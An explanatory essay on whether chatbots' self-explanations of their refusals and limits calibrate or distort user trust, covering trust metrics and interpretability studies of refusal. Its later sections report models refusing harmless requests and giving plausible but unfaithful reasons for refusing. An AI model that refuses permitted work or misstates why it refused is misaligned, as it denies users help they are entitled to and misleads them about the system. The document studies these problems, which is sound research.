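# Do AI systems' first-person explanations of their limits calibrate or distort user trust?

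## What it means for an AI system to explain its own limits

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often describe their own limits, in replies such as "I can't browse the web", "I'm not able to help with that because it could cause harm", or "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1987". These are first-person self-explanations, statements in which an AI system, speaking as "I", gives a reason for its own behaviour or limits. The companies that make these systems want such statements. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, introduces the current version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. Honesty in the Model Spec includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

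Whether an AI system's explanation of its own limits helps people depends on whether it is true and whether it makes their trust in the system more or less accurate. These are easy to confuse, but a false explanation can still steer someone away from a bad answer, and people may learn nothing about what to rely on from a true one.

### Where a chatbot's words come from

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. To write a reply, it adds one token, takes the lengthened text as its new input, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. The collection ends at some date, so the model has no record of later events unless other software supplies one.

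Pretraining alone produces a program that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides post-training methods into two groups. In instruction fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of instructions and suitable replies, written by people or other models, and adjust the model until it tends to produce similar replies. In reinforcement learning from feedback, judges compare replies and training makes the preferred ones more likely. The judge can be a model. For example, Anthropic has Claude critique and revise its own responses against a written "constitution", according to Fortune (2026).

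Models also learn to refuse at this stage, because some of the example pairs show an assistant declining a request. A refusal here means any response that does not deliver what the user asked for, whether because of inability, lack of knowledge or a rule. The model learns the wording of refusals along with the behavior, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that a phrase such as "I can't" is true of the model that learns it.

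A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives together with the user's messages. Von Recum and colleagues describe the assistant as a function, f(S, I) = O, where S is the system prompt, I the conversation so far and O the reply. Changing S can change the reply to the same question, yet the user often sees only I and O. Anthropic publishes its chatbot's system prompts, while other labs keep theirs private, according to Lawfare.

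*Claude's Constitution*, the document by Askell and Carlsmith that Anthropic uses in training, gives the example of an airline whose system prompt includes "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." They want Claude to comply, as a new employee would, on the assumption that the airline wishes to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays. The airline need not state its reason, and if it doesn't, a customer who asks Claude for one can get only a guess.

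The last source of words is separate programs, called classifiers or filters, that may screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and sometimes block legitimate requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and a filter blocked the request in 2% of cases. They left those cases out of their analysis of how models phrase refusals because the model hadn't written anything.

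The message a user reads after such a block may look like the model's report about itself but have been written by a programmer months earlier. In 2025 Anthropic told developers that its software would return the code "refusal" without a refusal message, and that they had to supply their own wording. Anthropic's sample code prints "Claude was unable to process this request". Under the current instructions, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the code comes with a category and an explanation, and the developer can retry the request on a fallback model, but the developer still controls what appears on the screen.

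### Cannot, does not know, will not

Sometimes an AI system cannot do what the user asks because it lacks a tool or an ability. A text-only model cannot return a picture, and a model may decline a hard calculation that it would otherwise get wrong. Sometimes the system does not know the answer because the event happened after pretraining, nobody knows, or the user asked for a bug fix but forgot to paste the code. It may also refuse because of a company's rule, a law, or a judgement that the answer could do harm.

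Von Recum and colleagues use a coarser division, "cannot" and "should not", and put missing knowledge under "cannot". Missing knowledge should be a separate category when the subject is trust, because a system that lacks a tool usually can't do the task, whereas one that lacks knowledge often answers anyway ("I'm not sure, but..."), and the user then has to decide how far to believe the answer.

Limits of ability and limits of policy can overlap. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a text-only model for a graphic image. The model can't make images, and its content policy would forbid this one anyway. "I can't create images" is then true but leaves out the policy. A user who believes it may go to a system that can generate images and be refused there under a similar policy.

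"Will not" also covers some limits that are much firmer than others. OpenAI, in its account of the Model Spec, separates a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from a larger set of defaults. A hard rule applies to a request for help with a bomb. The policy against abusive language is a default, so a user who asks for a roast can generally get one. An AI system could say "I can't do that" in either case, but asking again is worthwhile only if the limit is a default.

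AI systems can also fail to state their limits. Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Art of Saying No* that models should decline incomplete, unsupported and indeterminate requests as well as unsafe ones. In some of the categories that earlier work had neglected, they found that models like GPT-4 wrongly complied with as many as 30% of requests. In these cases, the user gets a confident answer instead of a statement of the model's limits.

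### One reply and five causes

Suppose a farm manager sends a photograph of two pesticide labels to the chat assistant in a supplier's app and asks whether the products can be stored in the same shed. The assistant replies, "I'm unable to help with that." That reply could have at least five different causes.

| What produced the reply | Kind of limit | What the manager should do next |
|---|---|---|
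| The app passes only text to the model, so the photograph never arrives | Cannot | Type out the names of the products |
| The photograph arrives, but one product is newer than the model's training text and its label omits storage advice | Does not know | Paste in the safety data sheet |
| The supplier's system prompt confines the assistant to orders and deliveries | Will not (company rule) | Ask somewhere else; rewording is wasted effort |
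| Post-training has made the model wary of questions about combining toxic chemicals | Will not (harm judgement) | Explain that the aim is safe storage |
| A filter mistakes the message for a question about chemical weapons, and the app shows its stock sentence | Will not (outside the model) | Reword the question, or try a different model |

The right next step depends on the kind of limit. A manager who mistakes a filter error for a missing ability may give up on a question that might have got through with slightly different wording. If she mistakes the supplier's rule for a judgement about danger, she may explain her good intentions at length, which won't change the result.

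Askell and Carlsmith ask that Claude, at a minimum, always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, "even if it can't say why", so that they can look for help elsewhere. The bare sentence meets that minimum, and if the refusal comes from the supplier's rule, it is about all the manager needs. If the refusal has one of the other four causes, the sentence leaves out what she could change to get an answer.

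A fuller reply would include a stated reason, which is the explanation the system gives for refusing. The cause is whatever in the model, its instructions or the surrounding software actually produced the refusal. A self-explanation is faithful to the degree that the stated reason matches the cause. Plausibility is a separate property, the degree to which the explanation sounds right to a listener. In the farm manager's case, any of the five causes would be a plausible reason.

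### Two things that people call an explanation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 17 times 23, gets 391, and asks why. A good reply would explain that 17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 3 is 51, and the two add up to 391. Anyone can check this arithmetic without knowing anything about language models. It shows that the answer is correct, but it doesn't show whether the system reached 391 by those steps.

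In computer science, an explanation of a model's output has mostly meant an account of the mechanism that produced it, drawn from the training data, the parameters or the activity inside the network. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) contrasts this with the explanations chatbots give of their own outputs. When a user asks for such an explanation, the model runs again and predicts a new text, one token at a time. Sarkar argues that if this second run has no access to a record of the earlier computation, the new text cannot report that computation. The same problem remains when a single prompt asks for both answer and explanation, although asking for an explanation may improve the answer. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", a text that stands outside the output it appears to explain.

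*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction but reaches a different conclusion. On this account, people cannot observe their own neurons when they justify a decision, so both humans and models explain at the level of content, and critics who complain that models "cannot explain themselves" are asking for an account of mechanism that no human speaker provides either. Sarkar accepts the point about people, and the disagreement is mostly about what listeners think they are getting.

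The ambiguity often matters little for an ordinary answer. If a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula, Sarkar observes, an explanation of what the formula does is far more useful than an explanation of the network that wrote it. Refusals are harder because the user has no output to check. Suppose the chatbot's reply to the farm manager had continued, "because storing some pesticides together can release toxic gas". The chemistry may be correct, but if the supplier's system prompt caused the refusal, the explanation is still false, and the manager can't discover that by checking the chemistry.

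### The distortion argument and the calibration argument

There is a case that first-person self-explanations mislead people and a case that they help. The distortion argument runs as follows.

1. Listeners take a first-person reason as testimony from someone in a position to know.
2. The model is not in that position.
3. Listeners do not discount the reason to allow for this.
4. So they form false beliefs about why the system behaves as it does.

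Sarkar argues that users expect a system's explanation of itself to carry special authority and may accept it at face value. His main example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing non-existent cases from ChatGPT. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it could be found in legal databases. This was a claim about the system's output more than an explanation of its behaviour, but the lawyer made the kind of error Sarkar describes by taking the system's word for it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models' explanations are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision, and examines whether training could change that.

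The argument needs another premise, that the guesses are often wrong, because someone with no special knowledge can still guess right. How often they are wrong may depend on what causes the limit. In principle, a model could report its system prompt accurately because the prompt is part of the text it receives, but that text does not include the workings of an outside filter.

The calibration argument starts from what users need. Calibrated trust is trust whose level matches how reliable the system is.

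1. To trust a system accurately, users need to know where it fails. They do not need to know its mechanism.
2. Statements of limits carry that information.
3. Users act on it, by checking an answer, supplying what was missing or going elsewhere.
4. So their trust becomes better calibrated.

Sarkar says an explanation should help a user judge whether the output is correct, how to fix it if not, and whether to trust it. None of these questions is about the network. The instruction in Claude's constitution to disclose a limit even without giving the reason rests on similar thinking. Statements about limits inform users only if they vary with the facts. Attaching "I may be wrong" to every answer does not help a user choose which answers to check. Whether users act on such statements is a question about behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest that the kind of reason a model gives may shape whether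 people revise a request, merely rephrase it or come to distrust the model, but they studied the models' texts and did not test users.

Both arguments can be sound, because the distortion argument concerns users' beliefs about why a system did something, and the calibration argument concerns their beliefs about where they can rely on it. If a supplier's app tells a farm manager that her question about storage is too dangerous to answer, when the supplier's prompt actually limits the app to orders, she gains a false belief about why it refused and a true belief that it will not advise her on storage. Sarkar's proposal relies on the same distinction. When a user asks a chatbot to explain itself, he would have it reply that "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour", and then offer arguments for and against its earlier answer. That disclaimer is itself a first-person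 self-explanation. If it is accurate, that is because a designer who knows how such systems work put it there, which requires no self-knowledge from the model.

But the two sorts of belief do affect each other. People predict how a system will handle the next request from their idea of why it refused the last one. The manager who believes the story about danger may expect the assistant to refuse an order for the same pesticide but give advice on storing seed. In fact, it would process the order and decline to give the advice.

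## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Trust is a user's expectation that a system will perform well, and reliance is what the user does with its output, such as accepting an answer or checking it. The distinction is central to *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on automated machinery and on trust between people. The review describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (human or machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The person's beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow.

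People can rely on a machine too much or too little. As an example of too much reliance, Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of too little, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. For AI advice, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when users can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

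A user who agrees with a chatbot may not be relying on it, because they may already have had the same answer in mind. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore used a sequential design, in which a participant typically answers alone, sees the system's advice, and answers again.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour can disagree

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording decisions. Lee and See warn that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

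People also rely on systems they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students, one of whom called AI "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The students trusted their teaching assistants more but avoided asking them, partly because they feared looking incompetent. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts of what they did.

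In a larger sample, the two measures were loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show that participants were relying on the right answers. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) points out that a high or low trust score cannot establish good judgement by itself, because that depends on whether trust changes with evidence about performance.

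### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) build that idea into a definition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. On their account, people trust a system to keep a particular "contract", such as giving correct answers or protecting private data, and they can trust it to keep one but not another. Trust also requires risk, so asking participants whether they trust a model does not measure trust if nothing bad can happen to them when it is wrong.

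Trust is warranted, in their sense, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust based on a polished interface is unwarranted, because the user would trust the model just as much if it got worse and the interface stayed the same. Such trust may never lead to disappointment, since a company with a large budget may well produce both a good interface and a good model. This definition suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it before and after making the system better or worse. The more trust rises and falls with the system's quality, the more of it is warranted.

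*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments close to this test, although they measured reliance instead of trust. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed consistently helpful assistants 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants no longer relied more on the helpful assistants.

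A chatbot's modest manner could work like the polished interface. A user may trust a system more because it often admits to limits. That extra trust is unwarranted if the system would make the same admissions at half the accuracy.

### Calibration and discrimination

Trust that is not calibrated to a system's reliability can be too high, which Lee and See call overtrust, or too low, which they call distrust. The simplest measure of the mismatch is a subtraction:

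calibration gap = mean user confidence − system accuracy

If a user is 90% confident on average and the system is right 70% of the time, the gap is +20 percentage points. (In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) use "calibration gap" differently, for the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence.)

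Opposite errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time in both history and geography, and a user is 100% confident in its history answers and 60% confident in its geography answers. If she asks equally often about each, her calibration gap is zero, although her confidence is off by 20 points in both subjects. Steyvers and colleagues avoid this problem by using the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving larger bins more weight. For this user, the result is 20 points.

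Both measures also fail to show whether a user can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Similarly, a user who is 70% confident in every answer from a system with 70% accuracy has a calibration gap and an expected calibration error of zero, but she still doesn't know which answers to check.

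She lacks discrimination, the ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones. Lee and See call a similar property resolution. Steyvers and colleagues measure discrimination with the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the user was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always ranks the two correctly.

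Often researchers know only which answers a user accepted. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, then use:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

### A worked example with 100 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and the user's average confidence equals the share of answers she accepts. The table compares what happens when the chatbot never hedges, when it adds "I'm not sure" to answers at random, and when its hedges tend to fall on the wrong answers.

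| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Calibration gap | False trust | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | +20 points | 30% | 66 |
| Random hedges | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 0 | 30% | 58 |
| Hedges that track errors | 60 of 70 | 9 of 30 | −1 point | 13% | 81 |

Without hedges, she accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Random hedges lower both rates to 70%. Her average trust now matches the chatbot's accuracy, but 30% of what she accepts is still wrong. She also makes fewer correct decisions (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one), because she rejects 14 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. With hedges that track errors, she accepts 69 answers instead of 70, but only 9 of them are wrong.

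A little algebra shows why random hedges can't help. Let p be the system's accuracy, a the share of right answers the user accepts and b the share of wrong answers she accepts. Then:

false trust = (1 − p)b ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

If a equals b, the acceptance rate cancels out and leaves 1 − p, the system's error rate. Making this user equally more cautious about every answer therefore doesn't change her false trust. Her false trust can fall below the error rate only if a and b differ.

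Lower trust is not necessarily better calibrated. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made users less confident and less willing to accept answers without making them more accurate.

General caution can still help if accepting a wrong answer is very harmful. In the example, random hedges keep the user from accepting 6 wrong answers but also 14 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. But above that ratio, a user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would do even better to reject every answer.

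False trust is also an imperfect measure. A user who accepts one answer out of 100 and happens to pick a right one has a false trust of zero, so researchers should also report how many of the right answers users accept. False trust also depends on the system's accuracy. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 30% with this chatbot and 5% with one that is right 95% of the time, without being any more discerning. Palod and colleagues controlled for this by having the AI give every participant four right answers out of eight. They also paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgement, so that they had something to lose.

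### Predicting what the system will do

Calibration and discrimination concern the answers a system gives. A user also has a mental model of the system, which is a picture of what it can do, why it acts as it does, and what it will do next. Mental-model accuracy is how closely that picture matches the system. Researchers can test part of it by measuring simulatability, which is how well someone can predict the system's behaviour on new inputs. They measure what an explanation adds by comparing the share of correct predictions with and without it.

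The task is to predict the system's output, including its mistakes. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed people a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. It labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. A participant who understands the program should expect such errors, even though the review is clearly negative.

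Participants saw 20 examples, predicted the labels of new sentences, and then rated how predictable the program seemed. Across 200 people, the correlation between those ratings and the share of correct predictions was only 0.05. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people's predictions got worse, but they felt just as able to predict the labels. After adjusting for other factors, though, the researchers found that people who rated the program as more predictable made somewhat better predictions, while those who trusted it more made worse ones. The program was far simpler than a chatbot, but the result is a good reason to test users' understanding instead of asking them about it.

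A test of simulatability for refusals can start by asking the user to predict which requests the system will refuse. The researcher writes a set of requests, records the user's predictions, and submits the requests to the system. Ordinary requests make a poor test because if the system answers 95% of them, a user who always predicts an answer will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about its limits. The set should include many requests near the boundary between answering and refusing, and the results should count correct predictions of refusals and of answers separately.

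A user may also need to predict whether rewording a legitimate request would turn a refusal into an answer. A change by the user that does this is a form of recourse. Researchers can check the prediction by submitting several rewordings, each more than once, since a chatbot may respond differently to the same message. The test is limited to legitimate requests because otherwise users would score well for knowing how to get around a safety rule.

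Users also benefit from knowing whether another system could answer, which researchers can check by sending the same request to other systems. A user can be right about one of these things and wrong about the others. The farm manager may learn from experience that the supplier's assistant never discusses storage and predict every refusal correctly. But if she thinks all chatbots avoid the subject, she will not look for one that could help.

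### Accurate reliance with a false theory

For example, a chatbot might tell a bookkeeper, "My tax database is updated every spring, so I may not have this year's rates." It has no such database. It learned about tax from its training text, which happens to end in the spring. But the bookkeeper believes the explanation, so she accepts its answers about older rules and checks anything recent.

Her policy works very well because nearly all of the chatbot's errors concern recent changes. Of 100 answers, 80 are right. She accepts 78 of those and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so her false trust is 2.5%. If her confidence again equals the share she accepts, her calibration gap is zero. The bookkeeper is right about what the system does, which Lee and See call performance, but wrong about how it operates, which they call process.

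The mistake does her no harm until she reaches a case where a database and a language model would behave differently. When the chatbot declines to give this year's mileage rate, she waits for the next update, although she could get an answer at once by pasting in the official notice. She also trusts it on obscure old rules as much as on familiar ones, because a database would store both equally well. A language model is more likely to be wrong about facts that rarely appear in its training text. Jacovi and colleagues warn that a user's predictions may depend on something that holds in one situation but not in the next, so good predictions do not prove that trust is warranted.

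Correctly understanding how a system works does not guarantee that a person will rely on it appropriately either. An engineer may be able to explain exactly how a language model produces text and still not know which of its tax answers are wrong.

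## The reasons models give for refusing and what produces the refusal

Researchers have mostly studied the reasons models give for refusing separately from the causes of the refusals. Some classify the reasons in models' replies, while others measure activity inside small models whose parameters are public.

### The reasons in the replies

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on harmful prompts. They ran four of the models both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and counted these as separate models, for a total of 16. In 3,200 cases, the models complied fully or partly 21% of the time and wrote a refusal 77% of the time. The researchers classified these 2,461 refusals by the main reason the model gave.

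| Stated reason | Typical wording | Share of refusals | Who or what is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics: the request is harmful, illegal or improper | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." | 70% | The user, for asking |
| None (a bare refusal) | "I can't help with that." | 23% | Left open |
| Policy: the model's rules or training forbid it | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | 6% | The developer, who set the rules |
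| Capacity: the model lacks an ability, access or information | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." | 1% | The system |

An ethical reason and a policy reason can both be true of the same refusal. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about making bombs because bombs kill people. "That would be dangerous" and "my guidelines don't allow it" are then both accurate. The ethical reason leaves out the developer and presents the judgement as the model's own. The policy reason leaves out the danger, but a user who hears it at least learns that a company set the limit and that another company may have set a different one.

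Many replies give several reasons, so Li and colleagues counted only the one closest to the words that refuse. A reply that calls a request dangerous and then mentions the model's guidelines would count as ethical, so policy may come up in more than 6% of refusals. The labels seem reliable, since two of the researchers agreed on the reason in all 77 refusals they both labelled, and GPT-5.5, which labelled the full set, matched the human label in 72 of them. The percentages cover only harmful requests. Capacity would presumably be a far more common reason for refusing everyday requests, where people ask for things a chatbot has no tool or information for.

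Models differ greatly in the reasons they give for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. GPT-4o and two Llama models account for 390 of the 567 refusals without a reason. The other models gave an ethical reason in 84% of their refusals and no reason in 9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited policy more often than any other model, in 21% of its refusals, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 cited capacity more often than any other, in 4%.

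The reasons also change between versions from the same company. GPT-5.3, a later OpenAI model, gave ethical reasons in 87% of its refusals, while GPT-4o had mostly given none when refusing the same prompts. The stated reasons alone can't show whether something different leads the newer model to refuse, because OpenAI could have produced the same change just by training it on differently worded refusals. Li and colleagues suspect that the older models' formulaic replies reflect cruder safety training.

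The cause of the refusal is certain only in the 58 cases where a filter blocked the request, and in those cases the model gave no reason. Filters blocked 9.5% of the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to Grok 4.20, about 3% of those sent to the newer Claude models, and none of those sent to the Llama and Qwen models.

### Asking for four phone numbers

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of refusal inside the model. They asked whether the same internal process is at work when a model refuses because it lacks knowledge and when it refuses because a request is unsafe.

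The difficulty is that unanswerable questions and unsafe questions usually differ in topic and wording too. The researchers therefore wrote matched sets of four prompts. In one set, every prompt asks how to find a phone number, and only the person or place changes:

| | The model should refuse | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
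| Safety | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | The building's management office |

The researchers started with 600 machine-written pairs of questions that models should refuse, filtered them, and added an answerable version of each question to make sets of four. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the 213 sets in which all six models refused the two questions they should refuse and answered the other two.

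A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer revises. In these models the list has about 4,000 numbers, so a hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the shift from one point to another has a direction. Son and colleagues computed a refusal direction in this space.

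1. Record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written any of its reply.
2. Subtract the hidden state for the answerable question from the one for its refused partner. Most of what the two prompts have in common, such as the topic and the sentence structure, cancels out.
3. Average these differences over all 213 sets. This gives one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals:

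   d(knowledge) = mean of [h(unanswerable question) − h(its answerable partner)]

   d(safety) = mean of [h(unsafe question) − h(its harmless partner)]
4. Do this at every layer, and compare the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions usually have a similarity close to 0. The similarity between the knowledge and safety directions rose through the early layers and peaked between a quarter and halfway through the network, at 0.70 to 0.79 depending on the model. When two directions have a similarity of c, a share (1 + c)/2 of each one's squared length lies along the line midway between them. That share is 85–90% here, so most of what separates a refused prompt from its answered partner is common to both kinds of refusal.

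Some of that common part may be unrelated to refusing. In the phone number example, both refused questions name a person and both answered questions name an institution, and subtraction would not remove that difference. The researchers did rule out shared sentence templates as the source of the similarity. They also repeated the analysis on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, with 125 matched examples based on a different dataset, and found a peak similarity of 0.76. The same accident of wording is unlikely to run through both datasets.

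### What the two kinds of refusal do not share

The two kinds of refusal are highly similar but not interchangeable. Son and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. A probe trained to separate unsafe questions from their harmless counterparts was right 80–86% of the time on the knowledge questions, about as often as on the safety questions. A probe trained on the knowledge questions was right about 95% of the time on those questions but only 58–63% of the time on the safety questions, where guessing would score 50%.

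So the safety probe seems to have detected something close to refusal in general, while the knowledge probe relied largely on cues specific to unanswerable questions, which could include unfamiliar names. The same asymmetry appeared in all six models and in two newer ones.

The researchers then looked for the layers where the two kinds of refusal separate. They took the part of the last layer's knowledge direction that the safety direction doesn't share, and measured how far each kind of refusal's average shift pointed along it at every layer. Both measurements stayed near zero through most of the network, then diverged sharply in the final layers. When the researchers translated the directions into vocabulary for one of the Llama models, the common direction in the last layer favoured words like "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated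 "presently" and "based" on the knowledge side from "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side.

Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify". On their reading, the model first commits to refusing through a mechanism shared by both kinds of refusal, and the deeper layers then specify whether the reason is ignorance or a prohibition.

### Does the reason come after the commitment?

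The shared signal gives some support to the idea that models refuse first and make up a reason afterwards. If a model is already heading for a refusal before it clearly represents the grounds, it could produce a reason to fit a refusal that would have happened anyway.

But "later" means deeper in the network. All of these measurements come from the last token of the prompt, so both the common signal and the specific one are present before the model writes its first word. The early layers also carry some information about the grounds for refusal. Even where the two directions are most similar, 10–15% of each one's squared length lies outside the common part, and the asymmetry between the probes is visible from the early layers on.

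The deeper layers also give some reason to believe a model's explanation, because if they separate ignorance from prohibition, the model has the information it needs to say truthfully whether it doesn't know or shouldn't answer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a similar division across more kinds of refusal. They computed directions for 11 categories in Gemma-2-9B, including hate speech, requests for unavailable abilities, and questions too incomplete to answer. Safety and content-policy refusals formed one cluster, and refusals for missing abilities or missing information formed another.

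Joad and colleagues typically found similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs close to 0, whereas Son and colleagues found a peak of 0.71 for the same model. Unlike Son and colleagues, they measured at one chosen layer instead of the layer of greatest similarity. They also took their prompts from existing benchmarks, so a difference between two directions can partly reflect a difference in topic. The matched prompts that Son and colleagues used are a fairer test of how much the two kinds of refusal share, but the benchmark prompts are closer to the variety of requests that a chatbot gets.

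The two studies support only a coarse distinction between reasons for refusing: "I don't know" and "I shouldn't" have different signatures inside these models. Neither study tested whether a model separates "this would cause harm" from "my developer forbids this", which is the choice between ethics and policy in Li and colleagues' classification. A model could therefore correctly report that it is refusing on principle but misidentify whose principle it is.

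The late split may also reflect only word choice. The last layers of a language model prepare its next word, so words like "privacy" would become more likely there if the model were just choosing a phrase that fits a question about a neighbour's phone number. The fitting phrase is also the true one in the matched prompts, because the researchers gave each prompt a single obvious ground for refusal. Anyone reading the question about Sarah Johnson could guess that privacy was the problem. A stronger test would use requests where the obvious reason for refusing differs from the real cause.

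### Refusals of harmless requests

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If such a refusal cites harm, it misdescribes the request, but harm could still be the actual reason for the refusal, because the model may have misclassified the request as dangerous.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that models don't always refuse a request because they represent it as harmful. The researchers compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. The hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the second. The researchers also found that a model may represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. If it then tells the user that the request could cause harm, the stated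 reason contradicts how the model represented the request.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports a different result. The researchers trained a classifier to tell harmless prompts from malicious ones by their hidden states, then applied it to harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. These overlapped with the malicious prompts. This suggests that the model confuses the two, and that it would be making an honest mistake when it gives "this could cause harm" as its reason. The results may be compatible, because a classifier that reads hidden states near the end of the input could be detecting the coming refusal rather than a judgement about harm. It is also quite possible that both kinds of error occur.

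Training can also create a cause of refusal that is even harder to explain. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines what is left of harmful training prompts after the harmful wording is removed, such as a mention of an ordinary event or a plea for help. Models trained to refuse the full prompts also learned to refuse some of these leftovers, and they were more likely to refuse a harmless question the closer it was to the leftovers in hidden-state space. Suppose many of the harmful prompts in a training set began "I'm desperate, please help me". A model might then refuse to answer a desperate person's question about a tax form. The faithful explanation would be that the opening resembled prompts the model had learned to refuse, but a chatbot is unlikely to say this, and a remark about the risks of tax advice would sound much more plausible.

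### When the reasoning comes before the refusal

Son and colleagues measured models before they had written anything. Reasoning models often write at length before they reply, and Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that this text affects whether they refuse. When they held the written reasoning fixed in four open-source reasoning models, each model's final decision to refuse or comply varied much less. In models trained to imitate a larger model's output, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could completely determine the decision.

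For these models, reasons written before the refusal are among its causes, so a reply that accurately summarises them would be at least partly faithful. But reasoning doesn't necessarily change how a model refuses on average. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, switching on the reasoning mode changed the refusal rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. It clearly changed the stated reasons in only one of the four models, Qwen3-32B, whose share of bare refusals fell from 18% to 9%.

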